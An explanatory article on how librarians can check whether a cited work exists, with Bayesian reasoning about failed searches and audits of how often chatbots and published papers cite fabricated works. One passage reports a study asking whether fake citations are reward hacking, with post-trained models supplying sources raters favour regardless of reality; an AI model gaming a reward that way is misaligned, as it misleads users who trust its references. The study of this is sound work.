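1. Look up the DOI, if the reference has one. If it leads to the right work, the search is over. If it leads to a different work or to nothing, the DOI is wrong, but the work may still be real, since people and chatbots both get digits wrong. A lookup can also fail for technical reasons. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of chatbots' answers about orthodontics, counted a DOI as absent only if both Crossref and the DOI resolver, the service that redirects a DOI to its web page, gave a definite "not found". Both checks are useful because Crossref is only one of several agencies that register DOIs.

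2. Search for the exact title, in quotation marks, on the web and in Google Scholar. AskAway advises its librarians to try a search engine before they start on a library system. If nothing turns up, that counts heavily against a recent article and much less against one that appeared only in print. A result needs a closer look as well. Google Scholar labels its placeholder records "CITATION", and they have no abstract and usually no link, because the software compiled them from other works' bibliographies. Tay has records of this kind for his own blog posts, which do exist, so a placeholder shows only that somebody cited the title. Ojala adds that the title search can mislead if the author who cited the work took the reference from Google Scholar in the first place.

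3. Open the journal's own contents for the issue. This is the most decisive check for an article, because an issue contains a fixed set of pages. If the article is not there, the reference is wrong as it stands. If other articles occupy its pages, as Downes found in a 2008 issue of the *Journal of Traumatic Stress*, a misremembered title cannot easily explain the failure either. The article could still be in another issue. Contents pages sometimes omit letters and book reviews, so the pages themselves are better evidence than the list.

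4. Check the author's list of publications. This can recover a real work whose journal or year is wrong. A failure is weaker evidence, because many lists are selective or out of date, and the author may be the part of the reference that is wrong. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found a reference that credited a real paper, "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", to three prominent researchers who had not written it. Their publication lists would be no help, but the title and the DOI both lead to the paper. A statement from the supposed author is much stronger evidence. According to Tay, the Bluesky post about the nonexistent paper he investigated came from the people it named as authors.

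5. Search a union catalogue, which combines the holdings of many libraries. WorldCat is the usual choice, and for a book this is the main check. Eddie Kristan, the reference librarian quoted by beSpacific, reasons that something missing from WorldCat may be a zine, a broadcast or other ephemera, but that he should suspect AI if it is supposed to be an ordinary book. He may then trace the title to a service such as Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing arm, in which case the book exists even though no library has catalogued it. For an article, the catalogue is mainly useful for establishing whether the journal exists and who holds the volume.

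As the Virginia case suggests, a librarian should ask the patron early on where the reference came from. A second searcher can help too. For *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, pairs of librarians searched independently for a chatbot's references, using PubMed (an index of biomedical literature), Google, Google Scholar and journal websites. A colleague may notice a mistyped name or think of another database, but she will not find a work that none of the databases cover.

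### What a failed search is worth

Emilia Marcyk told WKAR that she cannot definitively prove that an article does not exist, but she can tell a patron "here's where I'd expect to find it, and I'm not seeing it". In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, the psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue that some arguments from a lack of evidence are legitimate when one thinks in probabilities. Textbooks often treat such reasoning as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance, but Oaksford and Hahn argue that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Marcyk's reasoning is legitimate in this sense, and its strength depends on how likely she was to find the article if it existed.

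Let *p* be the chance, before anyone searches, that the requested item exists, and let *s* be the chance that the search would find it if it does. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that the item exists after the search has failed:

*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

The top of the fraction is the chance that the item exists and the search missed it. The bottom is that chance plus the chance that the item does not exist. Nobody has measured *p* and *s* for a real library's requests, so the cases below are illustrative.

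| Illustrative case | *p* | *s* | Real items missed, per 1,000 requests | Nonexistent items, per 1,000 requests | Chance that an item exists after a failed search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published work, reference from a dependable source | 0.98 | 0.95 | 49 | 20 | 71% |
| Published work, reference from a doubtful source | 0.5 | 0.95 | 25 | 500 | 5% |
| Record in a thinly catalogued archive, reference from a doubtful source | 0.5 | 0.4 | 300 | 500 | 38% |

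The two cases of published works explain why Marcyk could once be fairly sure that a citation referred to a real work. When nearly every reference she received was real, a failed search usually meant that she had missed the item, so it made sense to keep looking. If half of the references are invented, the same failed search makes it very likely that the item does not exist, even if she searches exactly as well as before.

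A value of 0.5 is much too low for library requests in general. DOCLINE, the National Library of Medicine's interlibrary loan system for medical libraries, filled 92.9% of 523,025 requests in fiscal year 2024. Libraries can only supply items that exist, so *p* was at least about 0.93 for those requests. It was probably higher, because some unfilled requests must have been for real items that no library could lend. Even if *p* is only 0.93, with *s* at 0.95, the chance that an item exists after a failed search is about 40%. However, staff may have removed some invented references before they reached DOCLINE, so *p* could be lower for the requests patrons first bring in.

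The librarian therefore needs the value of *p* for the particular request. It falls if the patron says that the reference came from a chatbot, or if the librarian has been unable to find other items on the same list. Downes also suggests being suspicious when someone suddenly finds a result that fits the topic very well after a long search. None of these signs proves that a particular reference is fabricated. The web post in Virginia listed one real source among its three, and according to Retraction Watch, two of the 14 references that the hospital librarian Waite checked were real.

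A failed search multiplies the odds that the item exists by 1 − *s*. With *p* at 0.98, the odds start at 49 to 1 in favour, and a failed search with *s* at 0.95 cuts them to about 2.5 to 1, a 71% chance. A second failed search of the same quality would reduce that chance to 11%, but only if it were independent, meaning that it was as likely to find items the first search had missed as items the first had found. Two databases that take their records from the same publishers have many of the same gaps. Grabarek's printed indexes were therefore a good choice, because they could list a 1970s article that nobody had entered in an online database.

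The formula also assumes that a search never appears to find a source that does not exist. Google Scholar's placeholders break that assumption, so a librarian has to find the work itself, or a reliable record of it, before counting a search as successful.

### Published works and unique records

Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". In the formula, such a record has a low *s*. A competent search has several chances to find a real published article, because libraries hold copies of the journal, indexers describe the article, and other scholars cite it. A letter in an archive, however, may exist in a single copy that nobody has cited.

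Archivists also describe much of their material in groups. A catalogue entry might read "correspondence, 1921–1934" and cover several hundred letters without listing them separately. A catalogue search for the writer of one letter would fail whether or not the letter was in the box. This is why the probability in the table's archival case falls only from 50% to 38%. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, examines the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. By the formula, the motto is strictly false, because any failed search that had some chance of success lowers the probability that the source exists, but it is close to true for a thinly catalogued archive.

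Staff would need a search with *s* of about 0.95 to bring the archival case down to 5%. Running the same catalogue query again would not help, so they would have to open the boxes. Even then, the letter could be in the wrong folder or in another institution.

Librarians can check the box number in an archival reference much as they would check a journal's contents page for an article. If a reference cites box 57 of a series that ends at box 40, the reference is wrong as written, but the document may still exist, because a researcher may have copied the number wrongly. Searching for the document elsewhere is harder than searching for a journal article, because an archival document often has no formal title and two people might describe it in quite different words.

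### Staff time

No published study appears to have measured how long staff spend on a request for a fabricated reference. Schneider names two librarians and at least half a dozen places they looked, but doesn't say how long they spent. The survey by Laird and colleagues may help, although its announcement says it will report how common these requests are and doesn't mention how long they take.

The nearest measured figure is the cost of an interlibrary loan request that a library could not fill. *How much does an interlibrary loan request cost?* (2020), a review of earlier studies, lists a 1997 study by Naylor that covered 13,088 transactions. Borrowing an item cost the library $8.51, and an unfilled request cost $4.68, or 55% as much. Prices have roughly doubled since. The $4.68 is an average over all the reasons a request can fail, including refusals by every library that owns the item,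 which staff can establish quickly. An invented article must cost far more if two librarians search the printed indexes for it, but it costs less if a librarian recognises it at a glance.

Requests for invented sources can be expected to take longer than ordinary ones, because a search for a real item stops when somebody finds it, while a search for an invented item runs through every check. Suppose, for illustration, that a librarian has five checks, that each takes four minutes, and that each finds 60% of the real items that the earlier ones missed. She would spend an average of 6.6 minutes on a real item and the full 20 minutes on an invented one.

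Skill does not necessarily shorten the search. *No, ChatGPT Can't Be Your New Research Assistant* (Hicks, 2023) describes Amy Chatfield, a medical librarian at the University of Southern California who could track down almost any article or book but was stumped. A failed search by someone like her is good evidence that a source does not exist, because she would probably have found it if it did. But she also has the most reason to think that one more search will succeed.

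Falls told Vergano that her library would probably let users know it must limit the time it spends on verification. That seems reasonable, and a limit is easier to justify when staff have good reason to doubt the reference. But a limit also lowers *s*, so more of the items that staff give up on will be real.

### Dismissing a real work

As librarians encounter more invented references, they become more inclined to assume that any item they cannot find is also invented. The table shows that if a library's requests were like the ones from dependable sources, staff who declared every unfound item fabricated would be wrong 71% of the time.

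Many suspicious references turn out not to be fabricated. Denny and colleagues searched by hand for 464 references that automatic checks had flagged in computing education papers. In 225, the title matched a real publication but the authors looked wrong. The other 239 had titles with no match in Semantic Scholar. They judged only 30 of the 464 to contain verifiably fabricated information.

For a library's purposes, even 30 is too high a count of nonexistent works. Seventeen of those references combined a real work's title with false details, including at least some invented authors, so a librarian could probably still have found the work by its title. Only 13 appeared to be entirely invented. If all 13 were among the 239 references whose titles had no match, about one in 18 of the 239 cited a work that did not exist. The strict definition may have missed a few more, but most of the unmatched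 titles evidently belonged to real works. The formula predicts this, because nearly all references in published papers are real and most failures to find a match will be due to errors in the search.

Some of the errors were in the records used for checking. Among 828 references whose authors did not seem to match, 229 were correct in the printed paper but differed in the electronic data of the publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery. One record gave the surname Chesñevar as "Ches nevar", so an exact search for the author would fail.

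Books and reports are at particular risk of being wrongly judged fabricated. *Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated screening may cover them poorly, along with websites, clinical guidelines and grey literature (material issued outside commercial publishing). It recommends a manual check when an automatic match fails, rather than treating the failure as proof of fabrication. A manual check can also miss a real source, and often will if the source is an obscure report from a small organisation.

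If the named issue does not contain the article, the librarian can tell the patron outright that the reference is wrong. The work might still exist in some other form, so on that question Marcyk's wording is better than "it doesn't exist", especially with a list of the places searched. A patron who knows that the librarian tried WorldCat and the journal's website, but not the organisation that supposedly issued the report, knows where to ask next.

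## How often chatbots fabricate references

When a patron says that a reference came from a chatbot, the librarian wants to know how likely it is to be fabricated. Researchers estimate this by asking chatbots for references, looking each one up and calculating what share are fabricated. Rates published in 2026 run from below 1% to 98%. Some chatbots fabricate references much less often than others, but the experiments also differ in what they ask for, what they accept as a match and which answers they count.

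### Student essays and literature reviews

The best-known early figures come from Walters and Wilder. In April 2023 they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 42 essay topics, typical of first-year college courses, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. They asked for papers of about 2,000 words that cited at least five scholarly sources. The 84 papers contained 636 references. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its 222 references, and GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its 414. The combined rate was about 31%, but it is a poor estimate for either model.

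Fabrication rates also varied widely with the kind of work cited. GPT-3.5 fabricated 73% of the articles it cited but only 23% of the books, so its overall rate would have been higher if the prompt had asked only for journal articles. GPT-4's rates were much lower, at 18% for articles and 8% for books, but it fabricated 16 of the 23 book chapters it cited.

Walters and Wilder also collected six earlier studies of ChatGPT, which found fabrication rates from 17% to 94%. The 94% comes from a study in which 17 of 18 references on geography were fabricated, a sample too small for a reliable estimate. The 17% covers only journal articles and might rise to 23% if book chapters and websites were included.

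Two years later, Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental disorders, each with at least 20 references, preferably from the last ten years. It fabricated 35 of the 176 references (19.9%). The rate was 6% for major depression (4 of 68), 28% for binge eating disorder (17 of 60) and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder (14 of 48). For each disorder, they requested one general review and one on digital treatments. Digital treatments have been tested in more than 100 trials for depression but only about a dozen for binge eating. For binge eating disorder, the rate was 17% in the general review and 46% in the review of digital treatments.

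The difference between depression and the other two disorders is fairly convincing, because both depression reviews had lower fabrication rates than all four of the others. The effect of a narrower request is less certain. For body dysmorphic disorder, the rate fell rather than rose, from 32% for the general review to 24% for the specialised one. There was only one review of each kind, so a single unusually bad answer could produce either a rise or a fall. Linardon and colleagues' significance tests also treat references from the same answer as independent.

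GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its references in 2023, and GPT-4o fabricated 20% in 2025. We can't tell from these rates whether OpenAI's models had improved, because nobody gave GPT-4 the same task as GPT-4o. Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for four times as many references, preferred recent ones and chose narrower topics.

### Larger audits

Researchers can check a few hundred references by hand, but experiments of that size cover few models. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from 13 developers on 40 fields of computer science. For each field, they named an example paper and asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references. They expected 375,440 references but could extract and check only 331,809, because the models did not always use the format their software needed. They counted a reference as fabricated if they found no work with a closely matching title,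 and by this rule 50.3% of the references were fabricated. The rates ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Hunyuan-A13B, a small model from the Chinese company Tencent. Claude Sonnet 4 fabricated 21.8% and GPT-5 50.9%.

Their prompt required the models to supply the full number of references and forbade explanations or apologies. A model asked for 30 references that could recall only 12 relevant papers had to make up the other 18 or break the instructions. Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference in fabrication rates between the longer and shorter lists, though one would expect these instructions to inflate the rates, especially for lists of 30. The lack of a consistent difference suggests that running out of known papers was not the main problem.

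Their software matched references by title alone, so it counted a real title with invented authors as real. Walters and Wilder would have counted such a reference as fabricated. The matching rule worked well by its own standard. When the researchers checked 400 of the supposed fabrications by hand, they disagreed with the software about only eight.

Averaged over the 13 models, the fabrication rate was lowest in computational linguistics (28.8%) and highest in digital libraries (80.2%), the field closest to librarians' own work. Claude Sonnet 4 fabricated 97.2% of its references in digital libraries, more than four times its overall rate. Some of the differences between fields may come from the example papers in the prompt rather than the fields themselves. In artificial intelligence, Grok 4 Fast fabricated every reference, and most were titles stitched together from the example papers.

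The supposed year of publication mattered even more. Of the references dated 2000, 27.6% were fabricated, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. A model that answers without searching relies on training data that includes few works from the last months before training ended and none from after that, but it can still generate a recent date.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) ran a comparable audit of ten smaller and mid-range models on 101 topics in structural engineering, biomedicine, climate science and language technology. The models produced 69,557 references. The headline fabrication rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. By field, the rate was lowest in language technology and highest in structural engineering.

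Those figures depend heavily on the matching rule. Naser's software gave each reference a score from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to a real work, with 60% of the weight on the title and 20% each on the authors and the year. Anything below 80 counted as fabricated. Naser then had another model, GPT-4.1-mini with web search, check a sample, and of 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79, it judged 71 to be real works. Moving the cut-off to 65 changes the results considerably:

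| Model | References | Share scoring below 80 | Share scoring below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Across all ten models, the lower cut-off reduces the fabrication rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. It suits a library better because most references between the two cut-offs are corrupted rather than fabricated, and a librarian could still find the works they refer to. Even 17.4% may be slightly too high, because 8 of 75 sampled references that scored below 65 were also real.

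The models also rank differently in the two audits. DeepSeek-V3.1 did far better than GPT-5 in the test by Xu and colleagues, but worse than the smaller GPT-5-mini in Naser's. The prompts may explain this. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed and to list at least eight, and GPT-5-mini wrote fewer than half as many references as DeepSeek-V3.1. Such an instruction helps a model that stops when it is unsure, but that model has no advantage when it must give a fixed number of references. So a ranking from one experiment is a poor guide to which chatbot a patron should use.

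### Recent works and seminal works

For each topic, Naser used one prompt to ask for the most important and influential papers ("seminal" works) and another to ask for significant recent advances from 2020 to 2025. The fabrication rate was 55.0% for seminal works and 74.1% for recent ones. Every model did worse on recent works, by between 12 and 24 percentage points. This agrees with the pattern by year that Xu and colleagues found, and would be expected if models memorize much-cited papers best.

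Some of the references must have come from outside the two framings, which had rates of 55.0% and 74.1%. An overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in its parts, so if every reference had come from one of the two framings, the overall rate would lie between those figures. It is 41.7%, and most individual models have rates below 50%.

The lower average probably comes from another part of the experiment, described in the appendix, in which Naser gave the models a list of candidate papers and told them to choose five. A model copying from a list of real papers is unlikely to fabricate references. If all of those references passed the check and the two framings supplied equal numbers of the rest, about 35% of the total would have to come from the candidate lists to bring the average down to 41.7%. That is plausible, since the models had to pick five papers from each list and name at least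 eight from memory. This explanation is an inference, because Naser does not give the breakdown.

If it is right, the headline rates for individual models understate how often a chatbot without search fabricates references when someone asks it for something to read. GPT-5-mini, for example, did 12 percentage points worse on recent works than on seminal ones, so by the strict rule its rate on recent works must have been at least 12%, even if it fabricated no seminal works. However, the strict rule inflates the rates, and the published figures do not allow anyone to correct for both effects.

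### A list of ten references

A low rate per reference can still mean that most reading lists contain a fabrication. If each reference has the same chance *f* of being fabricated, independently of the others, the chance that a list of *n* references contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

At GPT-5-mini's fabrication rate of 11.4%, a list of ten references has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.886¹⁰) of containing at least one fabrication. At the 9.3% rate under Naser's looser rule, the chance is 62%. The rate would have to fall to about 1% for nine in ten such lists to be free of fabrications.

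References in one list are unlikely to be independent, though. They share a topic, which the model may know well or badly. Each reference also becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so one invented entry could make another more likely. In the six reviews that Linardon and colleagues obtained, the fabrication rate ranged from 3% (1 of 35) to 46% (11 of 24). Applying their pooled rate of 19.9% to a list of ten gives an 89% chance of at least one fabrication. Calculating the chance separately at each review's rate and averaging the six results gives 77%. When fabrications cluster like this, more lists have none than a formula that assumes independence predicts, and the remaining lists have more on average.

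Librarians receive a different mix of references from the one chatbots produce, because patrons find many of the real works themselves. Suppose a chatbot fabricates 11.4% of its references and patrons find nine out of ten of the real works online. Out of 1,000 references, 114 are fabricated, and patrons fail to find about 89 of the 886 real ones. If they ask the library for everything they could not find, 56% of their requests will be for works that do not exist. A librarian may therefore be right to doubt most of the chatbot references she receives, even if most of the references the chatbot produces are real.

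### How the request changes the answer

Naser also told the models to explain each topic without citing any papers, and found no formal references in 3,030 answers. Naser concludes that chatbots fabricate references only because people ask for them, but the result mainly confirms that the models can follow an instruction not to cite.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, designed a better test of the effect of asking for sources. The experiment used open-weight models, which anyone can download, at several stages of training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it further, or "post-train" it, to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Naboulsi asked each version the same 900 questions, with and without a request for citations.

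Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models, while the three original base models fabricated less. The gap between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. A fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, fabricated more when asked for citations, and with the enlarged set of models the gap was 41.5 points. Naboulsi also tried asking for a longer answer instead of citations. The citation request had the larger effect, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in the one planned beforehand, so answer length does not fully explain the result.

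One possible cause is that people who rate answers during post-training prefer those that look well sourced and seldom check the sources. Models would then learn to supply references whether or not they can produce real ones. This would be a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. Naboulsi considers this possible but unproven, because a model that only follows a request for citations would behave the same way. The absolute rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because a third of the questions had no correct source and any reference given for them was bound to be wrong.

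How often chatbots fabricate references also depends on whether the user wants reading on a subject or the source of a particular claim. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three chatbots which study had reached a given conclusion, using 93 questions, each based on a retracted paper about stem cells. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated a study in 82 answers (88%), Grok 3 in 15 and ChatGPT with GPT-4o in five. DeepSeek-V3 also fabricated a study in all 20 answers to similar questions about papers that had not been retracted, so the retractions don't explain its result.

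DeepSeek-V3.1, a later version, fabricated only 14% of its references in Xu and colleagues' experiment. There it could name any papers on the subject, including famous ones, whereas each question about stem cells had one right answer, often an obscure one. A chatbot will probably do worse when asked for the source of a particular finding than when asked for an introductory reading list.

### Newer models without search

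Stronger models have been released since the two large audits, but fabrication continued in 2026. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked models without web search to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% contained a title that did not match any work in four indexes. That figure includes some old and very small models, such as Ministral 3B, whose rate was 98.4%. The rate for the five models first released in 2026 was 35.3%.

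This was a demanding task because in 50 of the 69 passages, Topaz and colleagues had removed a reference they had previously identified as fabricated, so there may have been no real paper that fitted the sentence well. The models rarely reproduced the published fabrication, and when they invented a paper, it was usually a different one.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of them. Leaving those out gives

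10.2 / (100 − 52.1) ≈ 21.3%

The lower figure is the share of requests that produce a fabricated reference, and the higher figure is the share of supplied references that are fabricated. A librarian who already has the reference needs the higher figure. By that measure, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever declined and fabricated 13.0% of its references, did better than Opus 4.8, although it also answered the questions that Opus 4.8 might have declined.

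Chatbots often cited real papers with the wrong authors. Topaz and colleagues called a reference verifiable if the title was real and an identifier led to the same paper. Of the verifiable references that named individual authors, 51.7% named them correctly, and most of the rest gave the correct first author followed by invented co-authors. About 77% of the references from each of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were verifiable, but Opus 4.6 gave the right authors in 78.7% of those and Sonnet 4.5 in 28.7%.

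Results were better on an easier task. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 the titles and abstracts of 1,000 published papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, again without search. It tested two settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. At low effort, 78.3% of the references matched a real work on title and authors, 9.4% were possible matches and 12.4% had no acceptable match. At high effort, the figures were 84.8%, 8.5% and 6.8%.

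Mobini and colleagues point out that not all of the unmatched references are fabricated. Some of the possible matches may be fabricated, however. The true fabrication rate at high effort is therefore probably around 7%, but it would be about 15% if every possible match were also fabricated. The papers in the test were all published in leading journals from 1999 to 2021, so there was a good chance that the model's training data included the related literature. Even so, at low effort, the average share of verified references ranged from 53% to 86% across fields.

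At high effort, the model mostly cited different works, not just the same ones with corrected details. Only 37% of the references in the low-effort lists appeared again. It is unclear whether the model recalled references better or only chose works that were easier to cite correctly.

A user can also see more fabricated references if chatbots cite more sources, even if the fabrication rate stays the same. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level mathematics problems, compares models from 2025 and 2026 that answered without internet access. It reports that newer models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen cited far more sources than their predecessors. The number of fabricated references per answer rose in all four pairs of models, even where the fabricated share did not. The paper conjectures that developers now train models to search for sources and cite them, and that the models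 keep citing when search is unavailable. A library that counts requests would notice the higher number whatever the cause.

### When the chatbot can search

Xu and colleagues ran each of their 13 models with and without online search, and search did not reliably help. The average rate was 52.7% without it and 54.8% with it. Nine models changed by less than one percentage point. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, improved by almost eight points, while GPT-5 got worse, from 42.5% to 59.0%.

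These results don't show that search is useless. The researchers switched it on through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and they warn that this may not have activated each company's own search system. Their prompt also asked for references based on the model's knowledge of the field, which did little to prompt a search. If most of the models never searched, the results would barely change, as the researchers found. They also turned on step-by-step reasoning at the same time, so even the larger changes may not have come from search.

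Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with the companies' own search tools. They gave the models the title and an author of each of 931 real papers and asked for a full reference in BibTeX, a standard format for bibliography software. The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 points lower for recent papers than for highly cited older ones. The models were probably still relying partly on memory, because a paper's age should have made less difference if they had copied everything from what they found online. Every requested paper was real, so the experiment measures how often models corrupt references and cannot show how often they would invent a work.

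Research agents, which carry out several searches before they answer, seem to invent few identifiers. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave agents ten biomedical search tools and a set of unsolved research questions. Of the 4,863 identifiers the agents cited, 0.7% did not lead to a paper. Among the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim, according to an AI judge, or 10.6% according to a second judge from a different model family. In one case, an agent gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of a Covid-19 vaccine and named the right trial, but the identifier belonged to a study of eye disease.

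The 0.7% probably understates how often the agents made up an identifier. PubMed identifies articles by number, and most numbers in its range belong to an article, so an invented one will often lead to a real paper on another subject. Some of the wrong papers in the answers may have come from invented numbers. Others are real search results that the agent misread or attached to the wrong sentence, which makes them unsupported citations rather than fabricated references.

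*HalluHard* (2026), a difficult test built on 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, gives a rough idea of how much web search reduces errors. Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without search and just over 30% with it. Both figures include claims that a real source fails to support, so they are not fabrication rates.

No study appears to have measured how often the strongest chatbots of late 2026, with their own search switched on, invent works when asked for books and articles on a subject. The closest results suggest that the rate is well below that of models answering from memory, but they do not support a particular figure.

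### Invented web addresses

Chatbots that search the web often cite pages by address instead of giving full references, and they can invent the addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the addresses in ten systems' answers to a set of 100 research questions. They classified a dead address as stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had a copy of the page, and as hallucinated if it did not. By this definition, the share of hallucinated addresses ranged from 3.0% to 13.3% across the ten systems.

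The archive is incomplete, so some of those addresses may have belonged to real pages that it never saved. But the researchers did not count pages that blocked their software, and a few of those may not have existed. A chatbot may also invent an address for a real report, which a librarian can find by searching for its title.

For four of OpenAI's models, the archive had no copy of any dead address they cited. Web pages often disappear, so a system that copied its links from search results should have cited at least a few dead links that had once worked. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that these models may have made up some addresses, although they could not inspect the systems to confirm it.

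They also report that deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, hallucinated 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for chatbots that make a simple search. But they tested only two such agents. Google's, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, hallucinated 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's hallucinated 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the simpler systems. Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses, so the comparison mostly reflects that one product. Both agents have since been superseded.

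Google's agent also wrote longer reports, which widens the difference. It cited about 113 addresses per question, while OpenAI's cited about 41. At their respective rates, a typical report from Google's agent would contain about 15 invented addresses, and one from OpenAI's would contain one or two.

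## Fabricated references in published papers and search indexes

A patron who has never used a chatbot can still ask for a nonexistent work, because the reference may come from a published article. A psychologist at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England could not find two works cited in a journal article and asked the librarian Jessica Waite for help. Both were supposed to be recent, and Waite usually finds recent articles easily, but when she checked the journal issues, she found completely different articles in their place. Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds 'preposterous number' of fake references in paper from Springer Nature* (2026) reports that she then searched for everything else on the reference list, and that 12 of the 14 works did not exist.

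The article, about mental health after bowel surgery, appeared in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, a Springer Nature journal. Its author told Retraction Watch that she had submitted the wrong draft. She had used AI among other tools, and invented references had turned up with each revision. She had deleted some and kept others to check later, in case they were real but hard to find. She then supplied a second list of 21 references, but Retraction Watch could verify only four. The 25 references in her third list all seemed real. She said the article's claims stayed the same throughout. The journal later retracted the article, according to Tay.

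How often readers run into this problem depends on how many fabricated references have reached print.

### Four audits of published work

Four large audits have tried to measure how common fabricated references are. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and a letter to *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues (May 2026) each covered about 2.5 million papers and relied mainly on software. Naddaf and Quill, reporting for *Nature*, and Xu and colleagues used smaller sets and checked the suspicious references by hand.

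| Audit | Material | What it counts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references, 2020 to August 2025 | Unmatched references in excess of the level before ChatGPT | About 147,000 references in 2025 |
| Topaz's *Lancet* letter | 97.1 million references with a PubMed number, January 2023 to February 2026 | Papers with a reference whose title is in none of four indexes | One paper in 277 in early 2026 |
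| Naddaf and Quill | Just over 4,000 publications from 2025 | Publications with a reference to a work that does not seem to exist | 65 publications (about 1.6%) |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 conference papers, 2020 to 2025 | Papers with an untraceable or seriously wrong reference | 604 papers (1.07%) |

Zhao and colleagues searched for the titles of cited works in scholarly indexes, but did not try to decide which individual references are fabricated. They took references from three servers for preprints, which are papers posted before journal review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). They added a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles. Their software looked for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1%. A language model then removed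 entries that did not look scholarly and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A final search in Google Scholar matched some of those.

Some of the remaining references are real, so Zhao and colleagues used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, and they attribute the later rise to language models. Their regression is more elaborate, but in simplified form the number of fabricated references in a month is

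(*u* − *b*) × *N*

where *u* is the unmatched share in that month, *b* is the share before ChatGPT and *N* is the number of references. By August 2025 the excess, *u* − *b*, had reached 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. That amounted to about 12,700 references in one month, nearly two-thirds of them in PubMed Central. The annual figure of 146,932 assumes that the trend continued to December.

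The formula works only if *b* would have stayed the same without chatbots. If authors had also begun to cite more real works that indexes miss, it would count those as fabricated. Zhao and colleagues found that the excess was larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44). Fast-moving fields might both use more AI and cite more brand-new work, which could also explain this correlation. But Zhao and colleagues found the same relationship among individual papers, and the excess on SSRN seems too large to be explained by a change in citing habits.

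Topaz and colleagues looked for individual fabrications. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, they started with 125.6 million references from open-access papers in PubMed Central and kept the 77% that carried a PubMed number. Their software looked up each number and compared the record with the reference. When the two disagreed, it filtered out formatting problems, partly with a language model, and searched four indexes for the title. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. One paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked 500 entries and estimated that 91% of the references the software called fabricated really were. They did not measure how many fabrications it missed.

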